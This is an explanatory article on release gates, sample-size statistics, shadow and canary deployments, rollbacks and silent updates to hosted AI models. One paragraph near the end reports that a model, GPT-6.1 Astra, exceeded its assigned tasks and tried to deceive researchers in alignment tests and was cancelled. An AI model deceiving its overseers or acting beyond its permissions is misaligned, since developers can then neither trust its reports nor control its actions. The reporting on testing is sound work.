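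Like a rubric score, a total can hide a serious failure. In tests of two small models, Commey found that general additions to a prompt could help with one kind of task and harm another. In the worst case, one model's passes on questions that required it to cite documents fell from 26 to 9 out of 30. If the other tasks had gained a combined 17 passes, an unweighted total would not have changed.

The best argument for human judgement is that people can act on evidence nobody planned to collect. A reviewer can read five odd complaints, realise that no chart measures what they have in common, and ask for a test. But judgement varies from person to person, and pressure can sway it. It also doesn't always favour caution, since people at OpenAI set aside the testers' unease and released GPT-4o.

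These methods work best on different parts of the decision. A team can use vetoes for severe harms, a weighted score for everyday differences in quality, speed and cost, and a person who can stop a release that passes both. That person should not be able to override a veto alone, because the pressure to release will be strongest when a veto is blocking it. An urgent repair may justify an exception, but a second senior person should approve it in writing.

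### Who should hold the decision?

Rao and colleagues list responsibility for monitoring among the field's open questions. In banking, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other US regulators, calls for "effective challenge" by people with enough expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the organisation to force a change. The guidance expressly excludes generative AI, so it is only an analogy here, but all three requirements make sense for an AI assistant.

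GPT-4o's expert testers seem to have had the expertise but not the power to stop the release. The engineer who wrote a change has expertise and perhaps power, but not independence. For the furniture shop, a good reviewer might be the head of customer service, who knows the returns policy and handles the complaints. An engineer from another team could explain the test results. For a clinical scribe, the reviewer should be a clinician whose pay does not depend on the release date. A small organisation need not set up a new department, since the Federal Reserve also says that the quality of a review depends on its rigour rather than on the organisation's structure.

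Whoever holds the decision will also have to deal with the false alarms, which increase with every channel and every category. If the shop checks 40 independent charts a day and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one that day is

$$1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 33\%$$

Over a year, the shop would investigate about 146 false alarms. At two hours each, that is 292 hours of work. Staff may start to ignore alarms long before the year ends.

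Agreement between channels is better used to decide what staff investigate first than as a condition for acting. Acting only when two channels agree would sharply cut the false alarms, but it would also miss the faults that only one channel can detect, and catching those is the reason for having several. A lone signal about a minor matter can wait a few days for more evidence, but a single credible report of serious harm needs attention at once, even if every chart is normal.

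## How should a release gate decide?

A release gate needs a rule that the team fixes before seeing any results. Hyperscribe's team reported no such rule, but *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) sets out a complete one. It also describes four weeks of using the rule on an AI assistant for marketing analytics made up of eight specialised agents.

### Five measures and three outcomes

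Whenever a developer merged code into the main version of the assistant, software ran a set of test scenarios on a staging copy, which customers do not use, and then calculated five measures.

| Measure | What it counts | Target | Reject below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Scenarios completed with no detected fault | At least 80% | 56% |
| Context preservation | Follow-up research questions in which the assistant keeps track of the conversation | At least 90% | 63% |
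| Latency | 95th-percentile response time | Under 15 seconds | Unclear |
| Safety | Attacks and other safety tests that the assistant handles correctly | At least 95% | 66.5% |
| Evidence coverage | Answers needing outside information that point to a source | At least 80% | 56% |

The program immediately rejects a build if any measure is below 70% of its target. Maiorano calls this outcome "rollback", although no customer has received the build. If no measure is that low but at least one misses its target, the outcome is "hold", and an engineer investigates. If the build meets all five targets, the outcome is "promote".

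The 70% threshold makes no sense for latency, where lower is better. The published pseudocode, an outline of the program, treats all five measures as if higher were better. Followed literally, it would reject a build that responds in 8 seconds and promote an otherwise good one that takes 20 seconds. It would also have promoted none of the builds in the study, so the real program must work differently.

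Another weakness of the target for task success is that it allows large regressions. Before the study, the assistant usually succeeded in 92–95% of scenarios, and Maiorano set the target at 80% so that developers could keep adding features. With 133 scenarios, a build could drop from 127 passes to 107 and still be promoted. To catch such a drop, a gate should also compare each candidate with the current version.

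### What happened in 38 runs

The gate ran 38 times across more than 20 internal releases, while the main scenario bank grew from 59 to 133 scenarios. A typical run took about seven minutes. The gate promoted 36 builds, held none and rejected two, both at the very start. The rejected builds had 100% task success and passed 97% of the safety tests, but cited a source in only half of the answers that needed one.

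Maiorano then removed measures from the rule and recalculated the decisions. Without evidence coverage, the gate would have promoted both rejected builds. Without the safety measure, all 38 decisions would have stayed the same. Maiorano did not remove the other three measures one at a time, but no build missed those targets in the published scores, so removing any one of them would not have changed a decision either.

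Maiorano concludes that evidence coverage was the main way to detect severe regressions. This reasoning is circular. The only severe regressions in the study are the two builds that the gate rejected for low evidence coverage, so removing that measure was bound to let them through.

Planting faults is a better test, and Maiorano's companion paper, *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), does this with a system that handles support tickets. Removing key safety rules from the prompt cut the share of replies that followed policy by more than 90 percentage points, and the gate rejected the changed system. It also rejected a subtler change that skewed where tickets were sent, although policy compliance fell by only 8 points on one set of tickets and 2 on the other.

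The main study shows much less about safety. The safety pass rate was 97% in all nine runs with 59 scenarios and all nine with 86, 98% in all four with 88, and 96% in all eight with 106. It changed only when the set of scenarios changed. Probably the same few scenarios failed every time, and a 95% target let the team promote build after build without fixing them. These runs don't show whether the measure would detect a build that had become less safe.

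### Did people agree with the gate?

Maiorano also took 60 individual test cases, 20 that had failed and 40 that had passed, and asked two people and an LLM judge to accept or reject each reply without knowing the original result. The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The judge agreed with the gate on 38 of the 60 cases, or 63.3%. Since the gate had passed 40 cases and the judge accepted 44, they would be expected to agree on 57.8% of cases by chance. Kappa is therefore only 0.13.

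The two people agreed with each other somewhat better (kappa 0.36) than they did with the gate (0.17 for one and zero for the other). The published figures imply that the second person rejected 10% of the replies the gate had passed and 10% of those it had failed, so the gate's result did not predict that person's opinion.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because 16 of the 20 failed cases failed for being too slow, which nobody can see by reading the reply. Maiorano reasonably argues that the gate and the judge catch different faults.

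The disagreement about cases that had passed is more worrying. The judge rejected nine of those 40 replies for faults that the task success measure is supposed to catch, such as cut-off text and invented product features. The sample was not a simple random one, so the 22% rejection rate can't be generalised to all passes. But with average task success at 97.9%, even a small share of wrongly passed cases would make the true failure rate several times higher than the reported one.

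Maiorano, the paper's only author, studied one system in staging for four weeks. No customers used the builds, so the study cannot show whether the promoted builds would have served them well. Maiorano reports that no promoted build led to a later rejection, but this finding relies on the same gate's verdicts. He claims only that the design worked for this system, and a team could sensibly copy the gate's structure and choose different thresholds.

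### Should safety and convenience share a formula?

A build that passes 67% of its safety tests gets a hold, because the rejection line is 66.5%. An engineer must then examine the build before it can be released. But Maiorano intends holds for narrow misses, which does not describe a build that fails a third of its safety tests.

The formula sets the rejection line as a percentage of the pass rate, but the harm depends on the failure rate. A stricter target therefore makes the rejection line more lenient.

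| Target pass rate | Failures allowed | Failures at the rejection line | How many times the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 44% | 2.2 |
| 90% | 10% | 37% | 3.7 |
| 95% | 5% | 33.5% | 6.7 |
| 99% | 1% | 30.7% | 30.7 |

Maiorano suggests a safety target of at least 99% for healthcare, but under the same formula, a clinical system could fail 30% of its safety tests without being rejected outright.

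One simple fix is to reject any build with more than twice the permitted failures. The minimum would then be 90% for safety and 60% for task success.

Even with a better threshold, the gate would count one failed test for revealing a customer's password and one for being slightly too willing to discuss a competitor. A 5% failure allowance is fine for borderline cases, but severe harms, unlike latency, need a separate list of cases that every build must pass.

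*RAGWarrant* (Krueger, Krause and Pocquette, 2026) describes a release gate for systems that search documents before answering. The gate blocks any candidate that has a security failure or lacks records of where the test data came from, however much money it would save. It then compares the remaining candidates on quality, cost and speed.

Their gate also has an "inconclusive" outcome for results that could support either decision. *AgentAssay* (2026), a testing framework for AI agents, sends such results to a person. Any gate with a modest number of test cases will often need this outcome.

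### How many test cases are enough?

Suppose an assistant passes 90% of 133 cases. If the cases are a random sample of what users ask, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{133}} \approx 5.1\%$$

The assistant's true success rate could therefore be anywhere from about 85% to 95%.

Comparing two versions is harder because both scores vary by chance. Suppose a team wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 87%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If it tests each version on a separate random sample, the number of cases it needs for each is

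$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.87 \times 0.13)}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}770$$

This is 13 times as many cases as Maiorano's largest bank.

Commey suggests roughly 400 to 600 cases per version to detect a five-point difference. That is about right when a system passes well over 90% of its tests. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes nearly 1,100 cases per version, because results vary more when the pass rate is closer to 50%.

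### Running both versions on the same cases

A team can reduce these numbers by running both versions on the same cases. Neither version then gets harder questions by chance, and the comparison depends only on the cases where their results differ.

Suppose 5% of cases change from pass to fail and 2% change from fail to pass, for a net fall of three points. The number of cases needed is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.07 - 0.03^2)}{0.03^2} \approx 600$$

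That is about a third as many. The reduction depends on how often the two versions agree. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that testing both models on the same cases typically cut the required number by a factor of 2.15, with a range from 1.3 to 5.4. Two versions of one product may agree more often than two unrelated models, which would make the reduction larger.

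Small benchmarks can miss real improvements even when both versions run the same cases. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates what a comparison on 60 tasks can detect. If a change makes no real difference, each differing result is equally likely to favour either version. Five differing results would then all favour the same version 6.3% of the time, and six would do so 3.1% of the time. At the usual 5% standard, the new version must therefore win at least six tasks, or 10% of the total, even if it loses none. A version that truly improved 5% of the tasks would pass this test only 8% of the time.

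Detecting smaller differences between systems takes a much larger test set. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compared ways of answering questions about videos. With 200 shared questions, the comparison could reliably detect differences of about 8 to 10 points, and with 900, differences of a little over 4.

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. Kotawala found that, among the top ten models on a benchmark with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small for the benchmark to resolve reliably. Allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject raised the number to six. Hyperscribe's benchmark has the same problem, because many of its cases share a patient.

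A shared set also gives the team a list of cases that used to pass and now fail. *AgentDevel* (2026) uses these changes, rather than the total score, as the main evidence for its gate. For a small team, this list may be more useful than any significance test. Seven new failures out of 133 prove little by themselves, but if a reviewer finds that all seven concern refunds, the team knows where to look.

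### When the same version gives different answers

Some of those new failures will be random, so a gate that allows none would reject many harmless changes.

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), which tests agents that process credit cases, accepts a new version if it gets no more than 0.5% of the previously correct cases wrong and clearly reduces the kind of error it was meant to fix. Both conditions are sensible, but the tolerance works only with a large test set. If the current version gets 120 cases right, 0.5% is less than one case, so the gate allows no new failures.

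The other remedy is to run each case several times. The team can average the results for ordinary quality, but for severe cases it should require every run to succeed, because even one data leak can harm a customer. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for testing business agents, recommends three to five runs and counts a case as passed only if they all succeed. This standard is demanding, since a system that succeeds 90% of the time on a case will pass five runs in a row only 59% of the time.

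The team must run the current version as many times as the candidate and score both the same way, or the candidate will look worse only because its test was harder.

Repeated runs do not replace new cases. Five runs of 133 cases produce 665 results but cover only 133 situations. If the assistant always passes 120 of them and always fails the other 13, the extra runs add no information about what the assistant would do with a different question.

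### Twenty checks, one false alarm

False alarms add up across a gate's checks just as they do across daily charts. With 20 independent checks at 5% each, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

So a harmless change would fail nearly two times in three. The team could lower each check's false-alarm rate to 0.25%, which would bring the total back to about 5%, but each check would then need nearly twice as many cases to detect the same fall. It often takes fewer cases to keep the 5% standard and rerun only the suspicious topic on fresh cases, since only a real fall is likely to appear again.

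If engineers try 20 useless prompts, the same arithmetic gives a 64% chance that at least one will seem better. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated a search through 100 candidates, all slightly harmful. When any candidate that passed an ordinary test could be released, a harmful one was released in 97.5% of trials. Tightening the standard to account for the 100 attempts reduced this to 3.0%.

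A team may well try 100 candidates on the same benchmark over a year, though most teams do not try that many at once. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) therefore divides one small error allowance among all the comparisons a team might make. Its method also limits feedback to whether each candidate passed, which makes it harder for whoever is proposing changes to tune the next one to the test. A team with enough fresh hidden cases for each decision needs these safeguards less.

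### How much worse is acceptable?

Many changes aren't meant to improve quality. A team may want a cheaper or faster version and only need to know that it isn't much worse. Releasing it whenever the test finds no statistically significant fall in quality makes weaker tests easier to pass, because the fewer cases a team uses, the less likely it is to detect a fall of any given size.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a version that is truly 20 points worse, when the team would accept a loss of at most 5. The test is imprecise, with a standard error of 10 points. A rule that releases the version unless the test detects harm would let it through 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% if the team required evidence that the loss was acceptable.

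The stricter rule is a non-inferiority test. Before testing, the team chooses a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss it is willing to accept. As *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains, the test starts by assuming that the candidate is worse by at least that margin, and the data have to show otherwise. If $\hat{d}$ is the candidate's score minus the current version's, $SE$ is the standard error of that difference and $\Delta$ is the margin, the candidate passes when

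$$\hat{d} - 1.645 \times SE > -\Delta$$

The left side is a cautious estimate of the difference. A candidate whose true loss equals the margin has about a 5% chance of passing.

The furniture shop's cheaper version would save $300 a day, and each wrong answer costs $2 to fix. At 10,000 requests a day, a 1.5 percentage point fall in accuracy would mean 150 more wrong answers, which would cancel the saving. The shop therefore sets the margin at 1.5 points.

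On the 450 benchmark cases, the current version passes 398 and the cheaper one passes 396. Twelve cases have changed from pass to fail and ten from fail to pass. The difference is −0.44 points, and its standard error is

$$SE = \frac{\sqrt{12 + 10 - (12-10)^2/450}}{450} \approx 1.04 \text{ points}$$

The cautious estimate is −0.44 − 1.645 × 1.04, or about −2.2 points. That is below −1.5, so the cheaper version does not pass. But the test has not shown that it is more than 1.5 points worse either, since it might be slightly better. The gate should therefore return "inconclusive", and the shop keeps the current version while it gathers more evidence.

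Staff then draw a new sample of 2,400 past conversations and run both versions on it. 64 cases change from pass to fail and 54 from fail to pass. The difference is −0.42 points, almost the same as before, but the standard error is now 0.45. The cautious estimate is about −1.2 points, so the cheaper version passes.

Generating both sets of replies costs about $400, plus the work of scoring them. If the estimated difference is right, the shop will save about $217 a day after paying for the extra errors, so it will recover the $400 within two days.

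Setting a margin this way requires putting a price on errors, which is possible for wrong answers about furniture but not for a hospital mixing up patients.

Non-inferiority tests also help when there are many categories. In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a version was worse by slightly more than the allowed margin in one of 32 categories and better in the others. A rule that tested for significant harm, corrected for 32 checks, released it in 99.7% of trials. A rule that required every category to pass a non-inferiority test released it in only 2.6%. The second rule needs no correction because a harmful version must pass the test in the category where it is worse, and adding other categories doesn't make that more likely.

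The drawback is that good versions often fail too. Zhang and colleagues applied a cautious form of the rule to small models that read handwritten digits, with only 35 to 37 test images for each digit. It approved no new model in any of ten trials, even though further training had raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9% in half of them. Krueger and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a set of prepared cases. Choosing versions by cost or speed alone reduced quality 25% of the time. Their gates allowed no such losses but blocked 66% of the cases. They warn that teams may start to bypass a gate that blocks too much.

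Small accepted losses can also accumulate. If the gate allows a loss of up to 1.5 points and each of ten releases loses one point, the tenth will be ten points worse than the original, even though every release followed the rule. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing each release with a fixed reference version or limiting the total loss. Keeping the reference version costs little if the team runs its own model, but a provider may retire a hosted one.

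### How an average can hide a loss

Commey's study of prompt changes shows why a gate needs a result for each category. It tested two small models on 30 cases in each of three tasks: extracting data in a strict format, answering questions from supplied documents with citations, and following instructions about things like length and layout. Commey replaced a minimal prompt with a longer one containing general advice that many developers would consider an improvement.

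| Task | Qwen 2.5, minimal prompt | Qwen 2.5, longer prompt | Llama 3, minimal prompt | Llama 3, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | 4 | 30 | 0 | 28 |
| Answers from documents | 26 | 16 | 19 | 16 |
| Following instructions | 20 | 19 | 20 | 24 |
| Total out of 90 | 50 | 65 | 39 | 68 |

Qwen's overall score rose from 56% to 72%, so a gate that checked only that score would have released the new prompt. But the model now failed nearly half of the questions about documents, up from 13%, which would have made it much worse for anyone looking up company policy.

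The gain in extraction was real but easy to achieve. With the minimal prompt, the models often broke the strict format by adding explanations or formatting marks around the data, and the longer prompt included an instruction not to. A team with these results could use the longer prompt for extraction and keep the minimal one for questions about documents.

Qwen's loss is unlikely to be due to chance. Only four document cases had failed under the minimal prompt, so at most four could have changed from fail to pass, alongside 14 that changed from pass to fail. Even in that least favourable case, chance would produce a split this uneven only about 3% of the time. Llama's fall from 19 to 16 could easily be due to chance.

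These probabilities are somewhat optimistic because the cases are not fully independent, since Commey generated many of them from templates. The checks also looked for citation marks and expected words, which do not prove that an answer is true. The study is therefore weak evidence about how much prompts matter in general, and Commey does not claim otherwise.

### Fixing the rule in advance

A written rule should also state which changes trigger the tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* proposes automatically running a compact set of important cases and past failures whenever the model, prompts or search ranking changes, or the documents get a major update. The tests compare each new version with earlier results to detect broken requirements, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal, and do not require identical wording.

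The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices agree such rules with it in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result would be acceptable, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Other significant changes generally need a new review. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. The main advantage is that the manufacturer commits to a standard before it has a finished product to defend. But a plan covers only the changes that someone foresaw, and it works best when the manufacturer controls the model. A company that rents a hosted model can secure only part of that control by contract.

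In September 2026, OpenAI's own tests did stop the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes reports that the model went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests and tried to deceive researchers. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision. The phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a narrow miss, though the reported deception sounds like a clear failure. Either way, OpenAI gave up a launch because of how the model behaved, which it had not done with GPT-4o.

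## What protects users from changes the gate missed or never saw?

A release gate can only test the cases it has, so a faulty change will sometimes pass. Other changes never reach the gate, because someone outside the organisation makes them.

For its own releases, a team can limit the damage by introducing a new version gradually, starting with a trial that no user sees.

### Running the new version unseen

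In a shadow deployment, the system sends each live request to both the old and new versions. Users see only the old version's reply, and the system stores the new version's reply for staff to examine. The test therefore covers whatever people ask during that period, including subjects nobody has written a test case for. It also shows how fast the new version is under real load.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends shadow deployment for high-risk clinical features. Nobody acts on the hidden output at first, so a mistake cannot harm a patient. The paper adds that a shadow deployment can show the effect on clinicians' workflow. That seems too hopeful, because clinicians spend no time correcting a draft they never see. The developer of an AI scribe could still compare each hidden draft with the note the clinician signed.

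The main cost is generating a second reply to every request. For the furniture shop, with 10,000 requests a day at $0.10 each, that adds $1,000 a day. Staff cannot read 10,000 pairs of replies, so they would use software to look for differences it can detect, such as a different number of days for returns.

Long conversations are harder to test this way because customers respond to the old version's replies, and the new version has to continue from those replies instead of its own. The team must also stop the hidden version from carrying out actions such as refunds, which some customers would otherwise receive twice.

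### How long can a rare fault stay hidden?

After the shadow run comes the staged release, whose first step engineers call a canary release. With 1% of traffic, the shop's new version would handle 100 requests a day. If a fault affects a share *f* of requests, the chance that it occurs at least once in *n* requests is

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^n$$

A fault that affects one request in 20 will almost certainly occur on the first day. The table shows what happens with a fault that affects one request in 1,000.

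| Share of traffic | Requests a day | Chance that the fault occurs within 48 hours | Time until the chance reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 18% | 30 days |
| 5% | 500 | 63% | 6 days |
| 10% | 1,000 | 86% | 3 days |
| 100% | 10,000 | Almost 100% | 7 hours |

Commey suggests starting with 5–10% of traffic and watching response times, errors and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours. That is reasonable for common faults, but this fault could easily go undetected.

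Someone also has to notice the fault and report it. If half the affected customers notice and 4% of those complain, the shop gets one complaint for every 50 faulty replies. The first complaint would take five days on average at full traffic and 500 days at 1%. In either case, about 50 customers would get a faulty reply before that complaint. Limiting the change to a small share of traffic therefore protects people mainly after the first complaint. If staff then need two days to find the cause, the fault affects another 20 customers at full traffic but probably none at 1%.

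The shop should therefore not wait for complaints. Staff or an LLM judge can check every reply, since there are only 100 a day. The shadow run is better for catching rare faults, since this one would occur about ten times a day in the hidden replies.

### How long should a team wait?

Some faults take time to appear, however many people use the new version. Claude Code's caching bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A customer who is told the wrong return period may not find out until the shop refuses the parcel two weeks later. The waiting period should be long enough for the slowest serious harm to show up, at least for changes that could cause it. A longer wait also delays the improvement for most users.

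Users' requests may also change during the wait. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that the comparison then rests on shifting data, and it treats the length of the wait and the margin for a rollback as settings to test by experiment. Running both versions over the same days helps, because a change in demand such as a Christmas rush then affects both groups.

### Comparing the versions on live users

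A/B tests take days or weeks, while offline tests take hours, so teams would like to skip the A/B tests. Schultzberg (2026) explains in *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?* that to do so safely, teams need a record of many past changes with both offline and live results, and the relationship between the two must be the same for future changes. The second condition is hard to verify, and the relationship can shift over time.

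Random error also makes offline tests look less useful than they are. In Schultzberg's example, offline scores explain 60% of the variation in live results, but a simple calculation puts the share at 24%. A company like Spotify, where Schultzberg works, may run enough experiments to estimate the true share. The furniture shop runs too few, so it still needs live comparisons for important changes.

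Software companies now sell tools that compare versions of an AI agent on real traffic. The monitoring company Datadog has added live experiments of this kind, according to InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026). Its documentation lists cost, token use and custom evaluation scores among the possible measures.

*From traces to experiments*, by Virani, Goetz-Weiss and Silva, describes how Datadog thinks customers should use such tools. A team first tests the change offline. It then splits live traffic with a feature flag, a switch that decides which version each user gets, and keeps each user on the same version. The team decides beforehand when the experiment will end, because if it stopped as soon as the new version was ahead, it would often mistake luck for improvement. A small wording change may need only a light check on live traffic, but a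 new model needs a staged release.

In one example, a support agent writes poor summaries of long conversations. The summaries average 68% for completeness, and 12% of the tickets for these conversations reopen, compared with 6% of tickets overall. The team predicts that a new prompt will raise completeness to at least 83%, keep the tone score at 90% or more and add no more than 10% to the 95th-percentile response time.

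This is a good prediction because the results could clearly prove it wrong. But the main measure is an evaluation score, and Virani and colleagues recommend using the same evaluators offline and live, so both tests will miss the same problems. The share of tickets that reopen would be a better main measure. About 350 long tickets per version would be enough to detect a fall in that share from 12% to 6%.

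### What a rollback cannot undo

If the new version does harm, the team returns users to the old one. This can be quick when the system keeps no records, because engineers only have to redirect requests. OpenAI took about 24 hours to do this with GPT-4o. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) contrasts a system that keeps no records with a robot, whose operators must restore the earlier version and then check the robot's state again before relying on it.

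Most AI assistants depend on other parts that may also have changed. Suppose the shop's new version came with a rebuilt search index for the help articles. The old version may not be able to read that index, so restoring the model alone could break the search. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) therefore recommends recording everything a version depends on and rolling it all back together.

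A rollback does not reverse what the faulty version has already done. If the assistant promised 40 customers a 30-day return period, the shop must still honour those promises or write to the customers. If a scribe put a penicillin allergy in the wrong chart, it stays there until someone removes it, and other clinicians may already have copied it. The old version may also be unable to read data saved since the release, such as orders whose purchase dates are in a new format.

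A team can prepare for this before the release by labeling every record and message with the version that produced it, so that staff can find the affected ones. It can also keep saving data in the old format until the waiting period is over, and require a person to approve refunds, emails and other irreversible actions while the new version is on trial. Approval takes staff time, but only for a small share of requests.

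### Changes that nobody sent to the gate

Some changes bypass the gate because the organisation does not think of them as releases. In *The Rollback Is the Product*, the software blogger paddo (2026) argues that configuration, data and automation triggered the worst outages of the past year, rather than code submitted for review. An organisation can send its own configuration and data changes through the gate, but not a model provider's changes.

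Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, also count undisclosed changes to standing prompts and request routing as silent updates. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the standing prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X.

Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documents and services of nine model providers. All nine offer model names with a version or date, but only five document a version that customers can pin. Many customers instead use an alias, a general name that the provider can point at a newer model. Only two providers publish a list of which version each alias currently refers to. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months. DeepSeek announced those changes, but they would still have surprised a customer who did not read the release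 notes.

One person scored the providers and a second checked the evidence. The results show what providers disclose, not how often they make changes.

Providers also retire models, which forces customers to move. Some hosts move them automatically. Groq, for example, redirects requests for certain old models to newer ones. Retirement dates can differ between hosts. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September. A customer who needed more time could have gained 143 days by switching hosts, but would still have had to test the new service, because a host may run the same model differently. Microsoft's Azure, for instance, adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default.

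### Production contracts and compatibility gates

*Test Before You Deploy* proposes that customers set their own standards for a hosted model in a production contract. This is a list of rules for how the model must behave in one product, each with a measurable threshold. The provider does not sign or see it. The customer groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause and runs each test several times. A compatibility gate then compares each group's result with the contract.

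The paper's example is an assistant that writes code for the server side of an application.

| Risk | Test | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty database code | Run the generated code against test cases | More than 95% pass, including certain mandatory tests |
| Output that other software cannot read | Check data in the JSON format | 100% follow the format |
| Insecure code | Run standard security tests | No violations |

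The team records the model's name and the time with each result. If a group misses its requirement, the team can rewrite the prompt, change the workflow or switch to a fallback model, and then test again.

Grouping the tests keeps improvements in database code from hiding a security flaw. The thresholds need care because the reliability of a "no violations" result depends on the test set. A model that passes all 50 security tests could still produce insecure code on up to about 6% of similar requests.

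The word "gate" is also misleading for silent updates. When a customer moves from one fixed version to another, the gate can block the move. When the provider has already changed the live model, there may be no old version to keep, so the tests can only warn the customer. When the provider retires a version, the customer can reject a particular replacement but has to choose one before the retirement date.

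The researchers tried the method with 25 prompts and seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. The prompts covered authentication, data validation and structured output, and they ran each one three to five times. They generated the replies manually through the chat website.

Tasks that required structured output changed most. Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in extra data, Sonnet 4.5 returned errors too early on some JSON tasks, and Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python. Database and authentication functions stayed stable across the models. This difference supports scoring each group separately.

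The evidence about silent updates is much weaker. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test, then failed a test for safe encoding the next day. The paper suggests that the infrastructure may have changed. But the researchers also saw identical prompts pass on one run and fail on another, so ordinary variation could explain the failure. The website showed no exact model version and gave no control over randomness. Most of the trial compared models with different names, so a customer can learn more from it about planned moves between models than about silent updates.

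The paper describes its trial as exploratory and gives examples of failures but no pass rates. The thresholds were chosen by intuition, and the paper lists finding better methods as an open problem.

### What the 2023 GPT-4 result measured

In the best-known case of drift, the share of GPT-4's generated code that was directly executable fell from 52% to 10% in three months. *Test Before You Deploy* says this happened without a version change, but the original study compared two versions, dated March and June 2023. A customer who had pinned the March version would have seen no change until OpenAI retired it.

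In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave both versions 50 easy programming problems and sent each reply straight to an automatic judge. The prompt asked for code only, but the June version usually added formatting marks around the code, which stopped it from running.

A reply from July 2023, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the test penalised this formatting without checking whether the code was correct. It distinguished a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). The objection was right, because when Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share of correct programs rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. With 50 problems, the rise from 26 to 35 correct programs could be luck, but there was no sign that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

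In another of their tests, formatting had the opposite effect. GPT-4 answered questions through a program that required replies in a set format, and its score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. The March version had found at least some of the right answers but had not written them in that format.

The choice of questions mattered too. The reply found that the study's prime-number test had used only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. On numbers that were not prime, the March version mostly guessed "prime", while the June version mostly guessed "not prime". The current version of the study uses 500 primes and 500 non-primes and still reports a fall in accuracy from 84% to 51%. The two results may differ because the reply left out numbers with small factors, which are the easiest to recognise as not prime.

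The strict measure was still the right one for a company whose product ran GPT-4's code directly, because the share of programs that worked as delivered had fallen by about four fifths. A team should therefore measure both whether the output works as delivered and whether it is correct after simple cleaning. If only the first score falls, a few lines of code that strip the formatting may fix the problem. If both fall, the team probably needs a new prompt or another model.

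### Which remedies does the customer control?

| Remedy | What it offers | What it cannot do | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model version | No move to a newer model without the customer's decision | Prevent changes in filters or servers, or last for ever | The customer chooses it, but the provider decides whether to offer it and for how long |
| Scheduled test prompts | An early sign that something has changed | Prevent or reverse the change | The customer |
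| Fallback model | Somewhere to send requests when the main model fails | Guarantee the same quality | The customer, if it has tested one |
| Notice from the provider | Time to test before a change | Help with accidental faults | The provider, unless a contract requires notice |

Pinning the model version is a sensible first step because it takes little effort and prevents the most predictable problems. But it would not have protected customers from Anthropic's routing fault, which sent requests to the wrong servers. Customers also have to trust that the version label is accurate, because Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets outsiders verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. The hosting company Replicate comes closest, with an identifier calculated from the contents of each version. An organisation has much more control if it runs an open-weight model on its own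 computers, but it then has to pay for the hardware and staff.

Scheduled tests can be very cheap if they only need to detect a change. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sends the letter "x" every hour and costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. It found a little under one suspected change per endpoint per year, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked about some of the changes, two providers declined to give details and two did not reply.

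The method needs the model's token probabilities, but only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on a large model marketplace supplied them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* offers an alternative that needs only the output text and costs a thirtieth as much as comparable methods.

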